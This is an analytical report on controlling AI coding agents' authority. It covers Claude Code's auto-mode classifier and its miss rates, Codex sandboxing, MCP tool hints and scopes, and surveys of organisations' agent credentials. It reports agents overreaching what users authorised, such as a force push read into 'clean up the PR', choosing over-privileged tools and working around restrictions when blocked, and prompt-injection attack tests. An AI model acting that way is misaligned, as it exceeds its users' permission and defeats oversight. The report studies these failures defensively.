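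The 17% is the figure that bears most directly on overreach, and it rests on about nine missed cases. (The first stage's 6.6% works out at roughly three and a half cases out of 52, so Anthropic probably averaged over repeated runs.) A standard way to express the uncertainty of such a proportion is the Wilson interval. With an observed rate *p̂* from *n* cases, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

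$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For nine misses in 52 cases, this gives a miss rate of 0.196 ± 0.102, so the classifier may miss roughly 9% to 30% of overreaching actions. One more or one fewer miss would change the observed rate by almost two percentage points.

Even this range is valid only if the 52 cases are a random sample of overreach, but Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do better or worse on those cases.

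In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to correct such errors, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

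In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who ran Claude Code with all prompts bypassed, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully. It said that the mode was meant for the first group. The August default put both groups in auto mode unless they had chosen otherwise, so justifying the change required evidence that few people read every request carefully.

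### Do people review commands any better?

The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task in a test environment where nothing dangerous could run. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through the session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

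Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the other combinations follow:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. A person clicking through prompts this way would therefore add almost nothing as a second check after the classifier. The sample is large enough that chance is not a serious worry, since the 95% interval for the testers' rate is about 12% to 16%.

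The result is harder to apply to programmers at work, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if they approved a bad command. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that approval fatigue would predict. But fatigue can't explain why they missed about five in six near the start. Low stakes may be part of the reason, and if so, an engineer whose live database was at risk would do better.

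The test also favoured the classifier by using clearly dangerous commands. In most of the March misses, the danger was obvious but it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Users have an advantage in judging authorisation because they know what they meant by "clean up the PR". The study did not measure how often people catch an agent that has interpreted their instructions too broadly.

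Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, and it presents the mode as a way to leave its newer models running for hours. A slight bias in the design could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points. But the study compares auto mode with people who approve prompts out of habit, so it cannot show that auto mode matches careful review.

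Data from real sessions support the same conclusion, though they have a different weakness. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that allow such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

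These are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged, which Anthropic does not give. If monitoring flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and the order would reverse. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so its users and their tasks may have differed from the rest. If auto mode sessions run longer, as Anthropic intends, each contains more chances for something to go wrong, so comparing by session would put auto mode at a disadvantage.

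Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier against deliberate attacks by inserting synthetic ones into real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo tested the new version on both the shared attacks and further ones Anthropic had never seen, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The test covered some broad failures, but the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% does not replace the 17% for overreach.

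The evidence makes a good case for auto mode over approving prompts out of habit, and a stronger one over having no checks. But the new default automatically moves only users who had kept the original prompts. Users who had made bypassing prompts their personal default keep that setting, though they may be asked once whether to switch, and those who bypass prompts with a startup option can continue to do so. Among the users it moves, those with very broad allow rules are probably safer, because auto mode suspends those rules, but users who read the prompts carefully lose a check that worked for them unless they change the setting back.

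Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An organisation can enforce this in auto mode by writing ask rules for the relevant commands, but it has to know which commands those are. Auto mode also makes Claude less likely to stop for clarifying questions, so the user has fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding before Claude acts on it.

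### Codex and the sandbox

Codex works within a technical boundary and, under the default approval policy described in OpenAI's *Sandbox*, asks the user only when it needs to go beyond that boundary. As of June 2026, when Codex worked locally in a folder under version control, it could by default read files, edit within the active workspace and run commands there without asking. Those commands had no network access by default, and Codex had to ask before using the network or writing outside the workspace. For folders without version control, Codex recommended read-only access, presumably because mistakes there are harder to undo.

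The operating system enforces these limits, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. They apply to every program the agent starts, so a script the agent writes can do no more than the agent can.

The two products treat the same action quite differently:

| Action | Claude Code in auto mode, November 2026 | Codex default, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project | Runs | Runs |
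| Run a shell command that changes only the project | Classifier reviews it | Runs inside the sandbox |
| Run a command that needs the network | Classifier reviews it | User decides |
| Write outside the project | Classifier reviews it | User decides |

Rules that users or administrators have added can alter most of these outcomes.

Codex's default is well suited to the problem of ambient credentials. It restricts writing and network access much more than reading, so an agent may well be able to read a cloud key in a configuration file, although administrators can separately deny access to files such as SSH keys. But the agent cannot use the key on a remote service while the network is off, and requesting network access triggers a prompt. In the notation of the four controls, *C* stays wide and *S* removes most of what the stray key would add. Claude Code's classifier should also stop an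 agent that searches for credentials, but the classifier is a model and will sometimes be wrong.

The sandbox gives less protection inside the workspace. A command that deletes uncommitted work there crosses no boundary, so Codex has no reason to ask for approval. Codex's default does protect committed work, because it makes the folder holding the project's version history read-only. Claude Code checks for uncommitted changes before sending a command that could delete them to the classifier.

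OpenAI says that the sandbox reduces approval fatigue because Codex doesn't ask about routine work, but it gives no approval rate to compare with Anthropic's 97%. Users may be just as inclined to approve the prompts that do appear, although they may pay more attention to rarer ones. Approval requests go to the user unless someone turns on the automatic reviewer described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The reviewer handles only requests that already need approval. It refuses those that pose a critical risk and accepts high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action does not run.

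In one direct comparison, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tested whether planted instructions could make an agent do serious harm. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review. These results are weak evidence about either approval system. With auto mode off and every permission prompt bypassed, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode's classifier to prevent. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate with full access was 19.03%, so Codex's controls cut it by about 70%. The test did not cover overreach or Codex's default setting, in which a person answers the requests. OpenAI had also released a new version of its automatic reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

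Codex lets administrators set both defaults and limits. In OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a "managed default" is a starting value that users can change during a session, and Codex restores it at the next launch. A "requirement" is a limit that users cannot override. For example, an administrator can require Codex to ask for approval and permit only the read-only and workspace-writing sandboxes, which prevents anyone from choosing full access. Similarly, Claude Code users can switch out of an administrator's starting mode with a keystroke, but they cannot override a deny rule or turn auto mode back on after an administrator has disabled it. Deny rules apply even when a user has bypassed the permission prompts.

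In June 2026, when an organisation managed these requirements through OpenAI's cloud service, Codex fetched them at startup or used a saved copy. If the fetch failed and there was no valid saved copy, Codex continued without them, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Administrators can avoid relying on a download by installing the requirements as a file on each machine.

Requirements also allow whatever they do not mention. Permission profiles, a newer system still in beta in July, can reverse this rule. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that Codex refuses any profile missing from an administrator's list of permitted profiles, including any that OpenAI adds in future versions. This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder proposed, but it takes effect only after the administrator has written the list.

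### Customers who build their own harness

Permission modes, classifiers and sandboxes are part of the harness, so a company that calls Claude or a GPT model through an API and writes its own harness gets none of them. If the company's code runs every request it receives, the sandbox and approval terms remove nothing, and the agent's effective authority is *C* ∩ *T*, which is whatever its tools can do with the credentials within reach.

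Someone who calls the Claude API from their own program gets no auto mode classifier. Anthropic's August announcement can obscure this, because it lists the Claude API among the places where auto mode was still optional and where Anthropic planned to make it the default. That plan applied to people who use Claude Code through an API account.

Anthropic also sells products that fall between these cases, and their defaults differ. The Agent SDK lets customers build agents on Claude Code's harness. Under version 2.1.302 or later, its runs start in Manual mode unless another mode is set, so calls that need approval fail unless the customer has set up a way to approve them. Managed Agents is a service that runs customers' agents on Anthropic's platform. On 4 November 2026, Anthropic changed the service's setup assistant to give a new agent's built-in tools an automatic policy labelled "Judge risky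 actions", though customers can ask for the tools to run without any check. Similar agents may therefore start with different defaults depending on the product used to build them, and agents built directly on the API start with no default permission settings.

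## What do tool platforms and protocols decide?

The services an agent calls also limit what it can do, whichever harness it runs in. The platforms that run those services have already decided how narrowly a token can restrict access, which tools a server lists, whether there is a read-only mode and whether it is on by default, and whether anyone can undo a deletion.

Organisations have the most trouble correcting token scopes, because they can't grant less than the smallest scope a platform offers. With a classic GitHub token, for example, an agent that only needs to read private code can also change it. A harness can hide a tool that a server lists, but the token still carries the full scope.

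The ability to undo a deletion leaves the agent's authority as it was and limits the damage from a mistake. A code host keeps old versions of each file, so a programmer can usually restore one that an agent deleted. Deleted database records are often gone unless someone has set up backups or the platform delays the deletion. (Railway, a hosting company, has changed both its tokens and the way deletion works.)

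### How a server describes its tools

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026. Developers download the protocol's main software libraries nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The harness requests a list of tools from an MCP server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts.

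The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) lets a server leave tools off the list it gives a caller if the caller's scopes do not cover them. But the server must not change the list because of the caller's other requests. If an agent has just read something confidential, the server can't respond by removing a posting tool from the list, although it can refuse the call, and the harness can hide the tool. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, so a harness that runs every call without asking still conforms.

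A server can also attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. If it leaves them out, these values apply:

| Hint | Question it answers | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

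The cautious values assumed for a tool with no hints are fail-safe defaults in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. A harness that followed them strictly would request approval before every call to such a tool. In March, however, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledged that many servers supply no hints and that harnesses vary in how strictly they apply these values.

A hint gives the harness information about a tool but does not restrict the tool. If a server marks a tool that deletes files as read-only, a call to it still deletes the file, and the harness may have skipped a confirmation because of the hint. Of the four controls, a hint leaves *C*, *T* and *S* unchanged, and it affects *A* only if the harness's approval rule uses it.

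This is why the specification requires harnesses to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a harness could use a flag it couldn't trust. The project settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each harness decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's Java reference page, *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, advises harnesses never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

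That advice may be stricter than necessary. A harness could act on an unknown server's "destructive" labels and ignore its "read-only" ones, because a false "destructive" label only adds a confirmation, while a false "read-only" label removes one. The larger problem is how harnesses determine which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol project, most treat any installed server as trusted, so a stranger's server is trusted as much as one that the company runs itself.

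Hints also describe one tool at a time, so they can't show which tools are dangerous together. An interest group is reviewing Model Context Protocol proposals for further annotations, including one by GitHub and OpenAI that would label how sensitive or trustworthy data is. A harness could use these labels to detect a dangerous combination, but something outside the model would still have to block it.

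### Does the model choose better when it sees a tool's privilege?

A platform could also state a tool's privilege level in the description the model reads. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this in October on eight models. They used ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios in which other researchers had found that many agents choose more powerful tools than they need.

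Each scenario has six tools, and any one of them can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager in a company's records. Three ordinary tools do this through the personnel system, with its usual checks. The three powerful ones bypass those checks, for instance by writing directly to the database. Each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error on the first call and works on the second, while the powerful tools always work. The agent has five turns, which is enough to retry an ordinary tool, so it never needs a powerful one.

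The researchers ran every scenario under five conditions. In the first, the model saw plain tool descriptions. The second added a privilege label to each description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The third kept the plain descriptions but instructed the model to follow least privilege and retry at the same level after an error. The fourth combined the labels with the instruction. The fifth, a control, gave each tool's typical response time instead of its privilege.

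The results for Qwen3.5-397B, the larger model that chose powerful tools too early most often, show why a single measure would mislead:

| What the model received | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool only after trying them | Completed without a powerful tool | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descriptions | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Response times (control) | 42.5% | 36.2% | 19.5% | 1.8% |
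| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

The labels halved early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. The model tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got an error each time and then chose a powerful one. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried ordinary tools more often, and the share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool rose by 32.4 percentage points.

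The pattern was similar on several other models. On DeepSeek-v3.2, labels cut early use of powerful tools from 18.6% to 5.7%, but the share of scenarios in which it used one at some point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. Kimi K2.5 was an exception, since labels alone raised its safe completions from 5.5% to 14.2%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool early even without labels (5.7% and 1.5%), and both completed the most tasks safely when given only the instruction. Claude often stopped after three errors and reported the failure, which counts as an incomplete task in the test, although an administrator might well prefer it.

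The control did not reduce early use of powerful tools on any model, so the labels did not help merely by adding text. Tool failures greatly increased early use. On two smaller Qwen models, it was 57% and 63% when the ordinary tools failed at first. When every tool worked from the start, the models used a powerful one in only 8% and 6% of scenarios. Anthropic's monitoring found the same tendency in real work, where agents most often tried to get around restrictions when something blocked them.

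The experiment probably overstates what MCP's present hints could achieve. Its labels separated the powerful tools from the ordinary ones perfectly, while real labels would contain mistakes. The labels also used a ten-point scale, whereas a read-only hint would be the same for all six tools in the personnel example, because they all write data. In a smaller trial by Parkinson and colleagues, showing only the class (read, write or administer) helped one of the two Qwen models and made almost no difference to the other.

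The same trial gives a reason to be cautious about who writes the labels. Labels kept most of their effect when 30% of their costs were replaced at random. This suggests they tolerate honest errors, but it also means that a model can follow a wrong label, so a dishonest server could give its most powerful tool a low cost. The experiment used simulated tools, ran each condition once and did not test enforcement, so it supports labels as an easy addition to a narrow token, not a replacement for one.

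### How MCP handles scopes

A scope, unlike a hint, can block an action because the server checks the token before acting. The rules about scopes in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) are optional and apply to servers that the harness reaches over the web. A server running as a program on the user's machine should instead take its credentials from the environment, where an agent with a shell may also find them.

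For a web server, the harness normally begins by sending a request without a token. The server refuses it and should name the scopes the request needs. The harness then asks for a token with those scopes, and the user signs in and consents. The token works only with that server, which must not accept tokens meant for other servers or pass tokens on.

If the server does not name any scopes, the harness requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the protocol, this list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use. But the Model Context Protocol project's draft security guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, and when a server does this, harnesses will request them all. The project defends this fallback by arguing that a general-purpose harness has no information about what each scope means, so the user and the service that issues tokens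 should decide. This relies heavily on a consent screen, which users who approve 97% of an agent's commands may not read closely.

Permissions can also grow during a task. If an operation needs a scope that the token lacks, the server refuses and names it. The harness should then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones. Let *Q*ₙ be the scopes that the harness has requested so far and *R*ₙ those that the latest operation requires:

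$$Q_{n+1} = Q_n \cup R_n$$

The set of permissions a harness requests can grow but never shrink, so that the harness does not lose a permission it still needs. An agent that starts with permission to read files and then edits one will keep requesting permission to write, even if it only reads after that. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, connects this rule with long tasks that span several systems and require more privileges along the way. The service that issues tokens can still grant less than the harness requests.

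Servers have a similar choice about how many scopes to request at once. The Model Context Protocol project allows them to request only the scopes an operation needs, but recommends that they also include related scopes that people commonly use together, because this reduces interruptions.

The rules do not cover everything that happens after a server accepts a token. An MCP server often uses its own credentials to act for many callers, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as the classic confused deputy position. The server has to check on every call that the caller owns the resource it wants to use, and the server's own token should give access only to what its tools need.

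Delegation between agents is less settled. An O'Reilly article argues that MCP adopted a sign-in model in which one person clicks "Allow" and one program gets a token. If that program hands part of the job to another agent, the second agent either uses the same token, with more access than its part requires, or works without one and leaves no record of its authority. The article's author is developing a protocol to fix this and so benefits if readers accept the argument. But the gap is real, because a token's scopes specify what its holder may do, not whether the user wanted this particular agent to do it.

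### Defaults in GitHub's and Supabase's servers

Platforms make further choices when they build a server on the protocol. Users can run GitHub's server themselves or use a version that GitHub hosts. According to GitHub's guide, users of the hosted version sign in through the browser and GitHub handles the scopes for them. This keeps them from mistakenly creating an overly broad token, but it also makes GitHub's choice of scopes the default for anyone who clicks through.

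The main settings are the same in both versions, according to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*:

| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool groups | Five groups on | Offers tools for repositories, issues, pull requests, users and context |
| Read-only mode | Off | Removes the tools that write |
| Lockdown mode | Off | Screens out content from people without write access to a public repository |
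| Scope filtering | Always on | Hides tools that a classic token's scopes do not cover |

GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode because strangers can put instructions for an agent in a public issue. When the mode is on, a request to read an issue returns an error if the issue's author cannot push code to the repository. The mode is off unless users turn it on. It would be a poor default for a volunteer project that gets most of its bug reports from strangers.

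The only protection that nobody can turn off hides tools that would have failed anyway, so users lose almost nothing by it. Read-only mode would stop some agents from doing their jobs, and about 17% of users have enabled it, according to the Model Context Protocol project. A protection that people have to find and switch on therefore reaches only a minority of them. Many of the other users may need write access, so the figure doesn't show how many agents have more access than they use.

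A tool server can also request approval itself. The July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server return a question instead of a result. The harness then gets an answer and resends the call with the answer attached. In the MCP project's announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database hosting company Supabase, welcomed this change because Supabase's tools would be able to confirm with the user before running a query that deletes data. He said this had been hard to add before because Supabase's server keeps no memory between requests and the older method needed an open connection.

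A confirmation of this kind helps even if a company's harness has no approval rules, as long as the harness can relay the question. It is still weaker than a narrow scope, because the server receives only the answer the harness returns and can't verify that a person gave it. A harness that automatically answers yes to every question would defeat the check.

### Identities and short-lived access

Tokens for people are designed on the assumption that a person is responsible for how they are used. Cloud companies now propose separate identities for agents, and their designs differ on when an agent may gain extra permissions.

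Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named human owner and a written purpose, instead of having several agents share a password. The organisation then gives the agent roles, which are named bundles of permissions. Microsoft recommends that each role match a small task, such as drafting a support ticket, and apply only to particular resources, data and operations. An agent that both investigates problems and repairs them should have one role for reading and another for writing. The organisation should also list the tools the agent may use.

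The agent has a permanent identity and normally works with a minimal role. When its workflow requires stronger permissions, it activates a more powerful role for a limited time and then returns to the minimal one. Each service should check the agent's role on every call, even if another system has already done so. Logs should record the identity, the role and the person on whose behalf the agent acted, so that an investigator can find out who authorised a change.

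Microsoft also describes how permissions become too broad without anyone planning it. A team gives an agent a general read role because that is quick. When the job grows to include repairs, the team adds broad write access instead of redesigning the role. In another common case, a team grants administrator rights to get a trial running and never removes them once the agent works. This is a plausible account of how a grant becomes a default, but Microsoft supports it with typical scenarios, not figures. Microsoft also sells identity and access products, and its recommendations leave most of the work to the customer.

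Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, describes a design from Cloudflare, a network and cloud company, in which the credential lasts no longer than the task. An organisation first writes a template for each kind of task, such as "may read these three tables and post to this channel". When a task starts, the system calculates a ceiling from the template (*P*), the authority of the person or system that started the task (*U*), the authority of the agent service (*G*) and the policies of whoever owns the resources (*W*). Anything outside the ceiling is off limits by default, and the agent's capabilities *K* can only narrow from there:

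$$K_0 = P \cap U \cap G \cap W, \qquad K_{t+1} \subseteq K_t$$

MCP's scope requests can only grow, so the two rules conflict. Silverlock resolves this by giving the ceiling priority. A harness may still obtain a new scope, but that scope cannot widen the current task or restore a capability the task has lost. An agent can gain a stronger role partway through a job in Microsoft's design, but needs a newly authorised task to do so in Cloudflare's.

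Silverlock's example is an agent that reconciles accounts every night. It collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. When the agent asks to read a protected ledger, the system closes the agent's routes to the processor and to outside support before releasing the data, but leaves the finance channel open. This prevents the dangerous combination of private data and an outside connection, which MCP's hints can't do. But the system will also block some harmless work, particularly while the organisation's data labels are crude.

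Silverlock observes that the people who write policies may grant too many permissions to avoid support tickets. Its system therefore looks for permissions that many successful runs have left unused and proposes removing them from future tasks. A person must approve each change, since an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency.

Cloudflare presents this as a reference architecture, and it sells the kind of network and computing platform a customer would build it on. The guarantees hold only if the agent cannot bypass the harness and network that apply the rules. A long-lived key in a configuration file could let the agent bypass them if it can reach the service that accepts the key.

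### Why a tighter default breaks existing systems

Both designs are easier to adopt for new agents than for software that already works. A script might use a broad token every night to delete a test database and create a new one with the same name. If the platform starts to require confirmation, nobody is there to give it. If the platform keeps deleted databases for two days, the name may still be taken. In either case, the change breaks a paying customer's system through no fault of the customer.

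Narrower scopes cause similar trouble. Suppose a platform splits one scope into reading, writing and deleting. If existing tokens keep all three powers, the change protects nobody who already has a broad token. If they lose the power to delete, every script that relied on it stops working. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance warns of a version of this problem with stolen tokens, where revoking one with maximum privileges disrupts every workflow at once. It is uncertain how many customers a stricter default would affect, and the number will differ a great deal between a young database service and a code host with years of automation.

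Giving notice can reduce the disruption. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project now promises at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The July version of MCP deprecated an older way for harnesses to register with a server, but the project kept it working for compatibility. However, old and new arrangements then run side by side, sometimes for longer than anyone intended. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation describes a typical case in which a team releases a new version of a tool, leaves the old one running so that nothing breaks, and assigns nobody to retire it. An old token with broad access can be left active in the same way.

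Another option is to apply the stricter rule only to new tokens or new customers, which breaks nothing but leaves existing tokens as dangerous as before. GitHub did something close to this when it added fine-grained tokens and kept accepting classic ones. It went further when it shortened the MCP server's default tool list, because that change also affected existing users. They could restore the missing tools with one setting. And unlike a script, which fails when it loses a scope, an agent that lacks a tool may find another way to finish its task.

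Recoverable deletion is probably the easiest protection to add to a platform already in use. The platform can report success at once, hide the data and erase it some days later, so most existing scripts would still work. The delay can cause problems for scripts that reuse a name immediately and for customers who must erase personal data promptly, and somebody has to pay for the extra storage. Recoverable deletion also doesn't help when an agent publishes private data.

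Platforms could give agents separate identities so that they can be strict with agents and lenient with old scripts. For example, a platform could require confirmation for deletions by an agent identity and let a nightly script run as before. This works only if the agent uses its own identity. If the agent finds the script's token in a configuration file and uses it, the platform will treat the agent as the script and delete a database without confirmation.

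## What do deploying organisations configure in practice?

A platform can offer an agent its own identity, but the deploying organisation decides whether to use it. Many organisations instead run agents through an employee's account or an account that several programs share. The choice affects how much access the agent starts with and who can revoke that access.

### Whose account does the agent use?

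The quickest method is for an employee to sign in and let the agent use their account. The employee decides whether to grant access, and the agent can then reach whatever the employee can. Some IT leaders rely on this as a limit, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, since the agent can't exceed its user's permissions. But employees accumulate permissions over the years. A sales manager who used to work in finance may still have access to payroll files, and an agent that summarises her sales calls will have it too.

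A development team that builds an agent for many users may give it a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. If other programs share the account, the agent also gets the access they need, and whoever chose those permissions may not have considered agents.

The third method, which Microsoft recommends, is to give the agent its own identity. This normally involves a security or IT team and takes longer, but the team can restrict the identity to one job and later remove it without affecting anyone else.

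All three methods are common. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 52% of surveyed organisations used workload identities (identities issued to software) for their agents, 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents operate as human users. The shares exceed 100% because an organisation can use several methods. The survey had only 228 respondents, and Aembit, which sells identity products for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. A larger survey by Delinea, another access company, found that agents act with their user's rights in about half of cases, according to Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles*. Part of the difference may be because Delinea also asked about AI tools such as chatbots, which people usually use under their own login.

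Responsibility for these decisions is spread across teams. When the Cloud Security Alliance asked which team owned agent identity and access, 28% of respondents named security, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% the specialist identity team. In Delinea's survey, 34% of IT leaders said the most recent access for an AI tool had come from a business team without oversight or an employee without formal approval.

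### Why temporary access stays

A team that revokes an old credential risks being blamed for an outage, so it has a reason to leave the credential active. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, lists the problems that companies had with credentials for software. The most common, at 38%, was disruption from causes such as expired or revoked credentials, and 34% had left credentials active for longer than they intended.

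Pilots are especially likely to leave access in place, because a team that loses interest in a trial may never formally end it. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that organisations had abandoned, discontinued or indefinitely paused 31% of their agent pilots. Cequence, which sells protection for agents, says many of these agents still had credentials for real systems but does not give a number.

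The person who could remove an agent's access may also have left the organisation. In an October survey of 1,000 senior finance staff, Delinea (2026) found that some agents had continued to operate after the person who deployed them left. Only 22% of respondents had a central record naming a single owner for each application. The Cloud Security Alliance found that only 15% of organisations reported a defined owner for more than about three-quarters of their agents.

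Some organisations let agents keep permanent access because they see no practical alternative. In a March survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, Delinea (2026) found that 59% lacked a workable alternative to permanent privileged access for agents and other automated accounts, and that 90% of organisations pressured security teams to loosen identity controls for AI projects. Delinea sells such an alternative, but the reported lack of one is plausible, given the limits of some platforms' tokens.

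### What do staff report?

The 1Password survey, conducted online between 26 May and 3 June 2026, covered 1,000 full-time employees at American companies with at least 250 staff. Half of the respondents worked in IT or security and half in development or engineering. According to Atwell, 71% said that agents had access to sensitive data such as customer information, intellectual property or personnel records. Agents reached unapproved data at 41% of organisations. Among developers, 40% gave agents persistent access, which nobody revokes when the task ends.

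An agent that answers customers' questions needs customer records, so access to sensitive data is not itself a fault. The 41% figure comes closer to measuring excess access, but it depends on what respondents know about their employer's approvals, and 71% also reported gaps in their view of which agents were using credentials. 1Password also reports that agents access roughly twice as much as companies have approved, though this compares types of data, such as personnel or regulated data, not numbers of files.

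The survey also asked "who is ultimately held accountable for the actions or behaviors of AI agents" in practice. The most common answer was team or department leaders (24%), followed by the person using the agent (19%), company leadership (17%) and the security team (13%). Another 5% said the agent itself. When asked who should be accountable, 65% gave a different answer from their first. An employee who grants an agent broad access may therefore reasonably expect someone else to be held accountable for the result.

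For its main survey, published in September, Delinea questioned 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 staff. Delinea (2026) reports that 99.7% of the organisations had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents could access. Only about half checked access against the policy in real time, and 42% had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, as Help Net Security notes. Among the other employees, 76% had bypassed the approval process at some point.

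The near-universal policies seem to conflict with 1Password's survey, in which 21% of respondents said their company had no formal approach to managing agents' access. Both results may be accurate, since a company can have a written rule about confidential data but no procedure for issuing an agent's credentials. The respondents also differed, as Delinea asked leaders, who are more likely to know about a policy and may be less willing to admit that their company lacks one.

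Delinea reports that 87% of IT leaders had seen an AI tool or agent access sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. According to Clubic, only about three-quarters of that group, or roughly 65% of all the IT leaders, had confirmed this, while the rest suspected it.

1Password and Delinea both sell access-control products, so each benefits if customers think they have a problem. This may affect which questions the companies ask and which results they publicise, though it does not make the answers false. The wording of a question alone can greatly change the answers. Cequence Security found that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, whereas 74% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents said agents often received more access than necessary. Even in Cequence's survey, only 33% said they gave agents least-privilege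 access, so leaders' confidence is poor evidence of what their agents can do.

### What do the configuration files show?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by examining settings directly. For *Scanning the Harness* (2026), Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues at the software company Red Hat studied 2,660 coding-agent setups in public GitHub repositories. They found broad execution grants in 2.5% of setups. In 3.8%, a skill (a packaged set of instructions for an agent) approved broad use of tools in advance. In 9.8%, the setup named an MCP server package without fixing its version, so a later version could change what the server does without anyone editing the setup. Allowing for overlap, 15.4% of setups had at least one of these three features.

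These rates are much lower than the surveys might suggest, but they cover only the settings that a team shares in its repository. A programmer's personal rules usually stay on their own machine, and Anthropic's figures on users who bypass prompts show how much those rules can matter. Public files also do not show which credentials an agent holds when it runs. Kapner and colleagues did not measure how many problems their scan missed or whether any caused harm. Their result suggests that very broad shared rules are uncommon in public projects, but it cannot show whether agents inside companies have too much access.

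The clearest evidence about neglected settings predates coding agents. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8% had too much access, which it defined as being able to write to the repository as well as read it. GitHub gave every workflow write access by default. Developers could change this with a "permissions" line in the workflow's file, but only about 900 files, or 0.2%, had one.

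The 99.8% therefore mostly measures how rarely people changed GitHub's default. It probably overstates how many workflows had unnecessary access, because the researchers selected repositories whose workflows updated the repository or used GitHub's API, and some of those workflows needed write access. Of the roughly 900 workflows where someone had set permissions, 62% were read-only. This suggests that many workflows could have run with less access, though people who edit the setting may be unusually careful.

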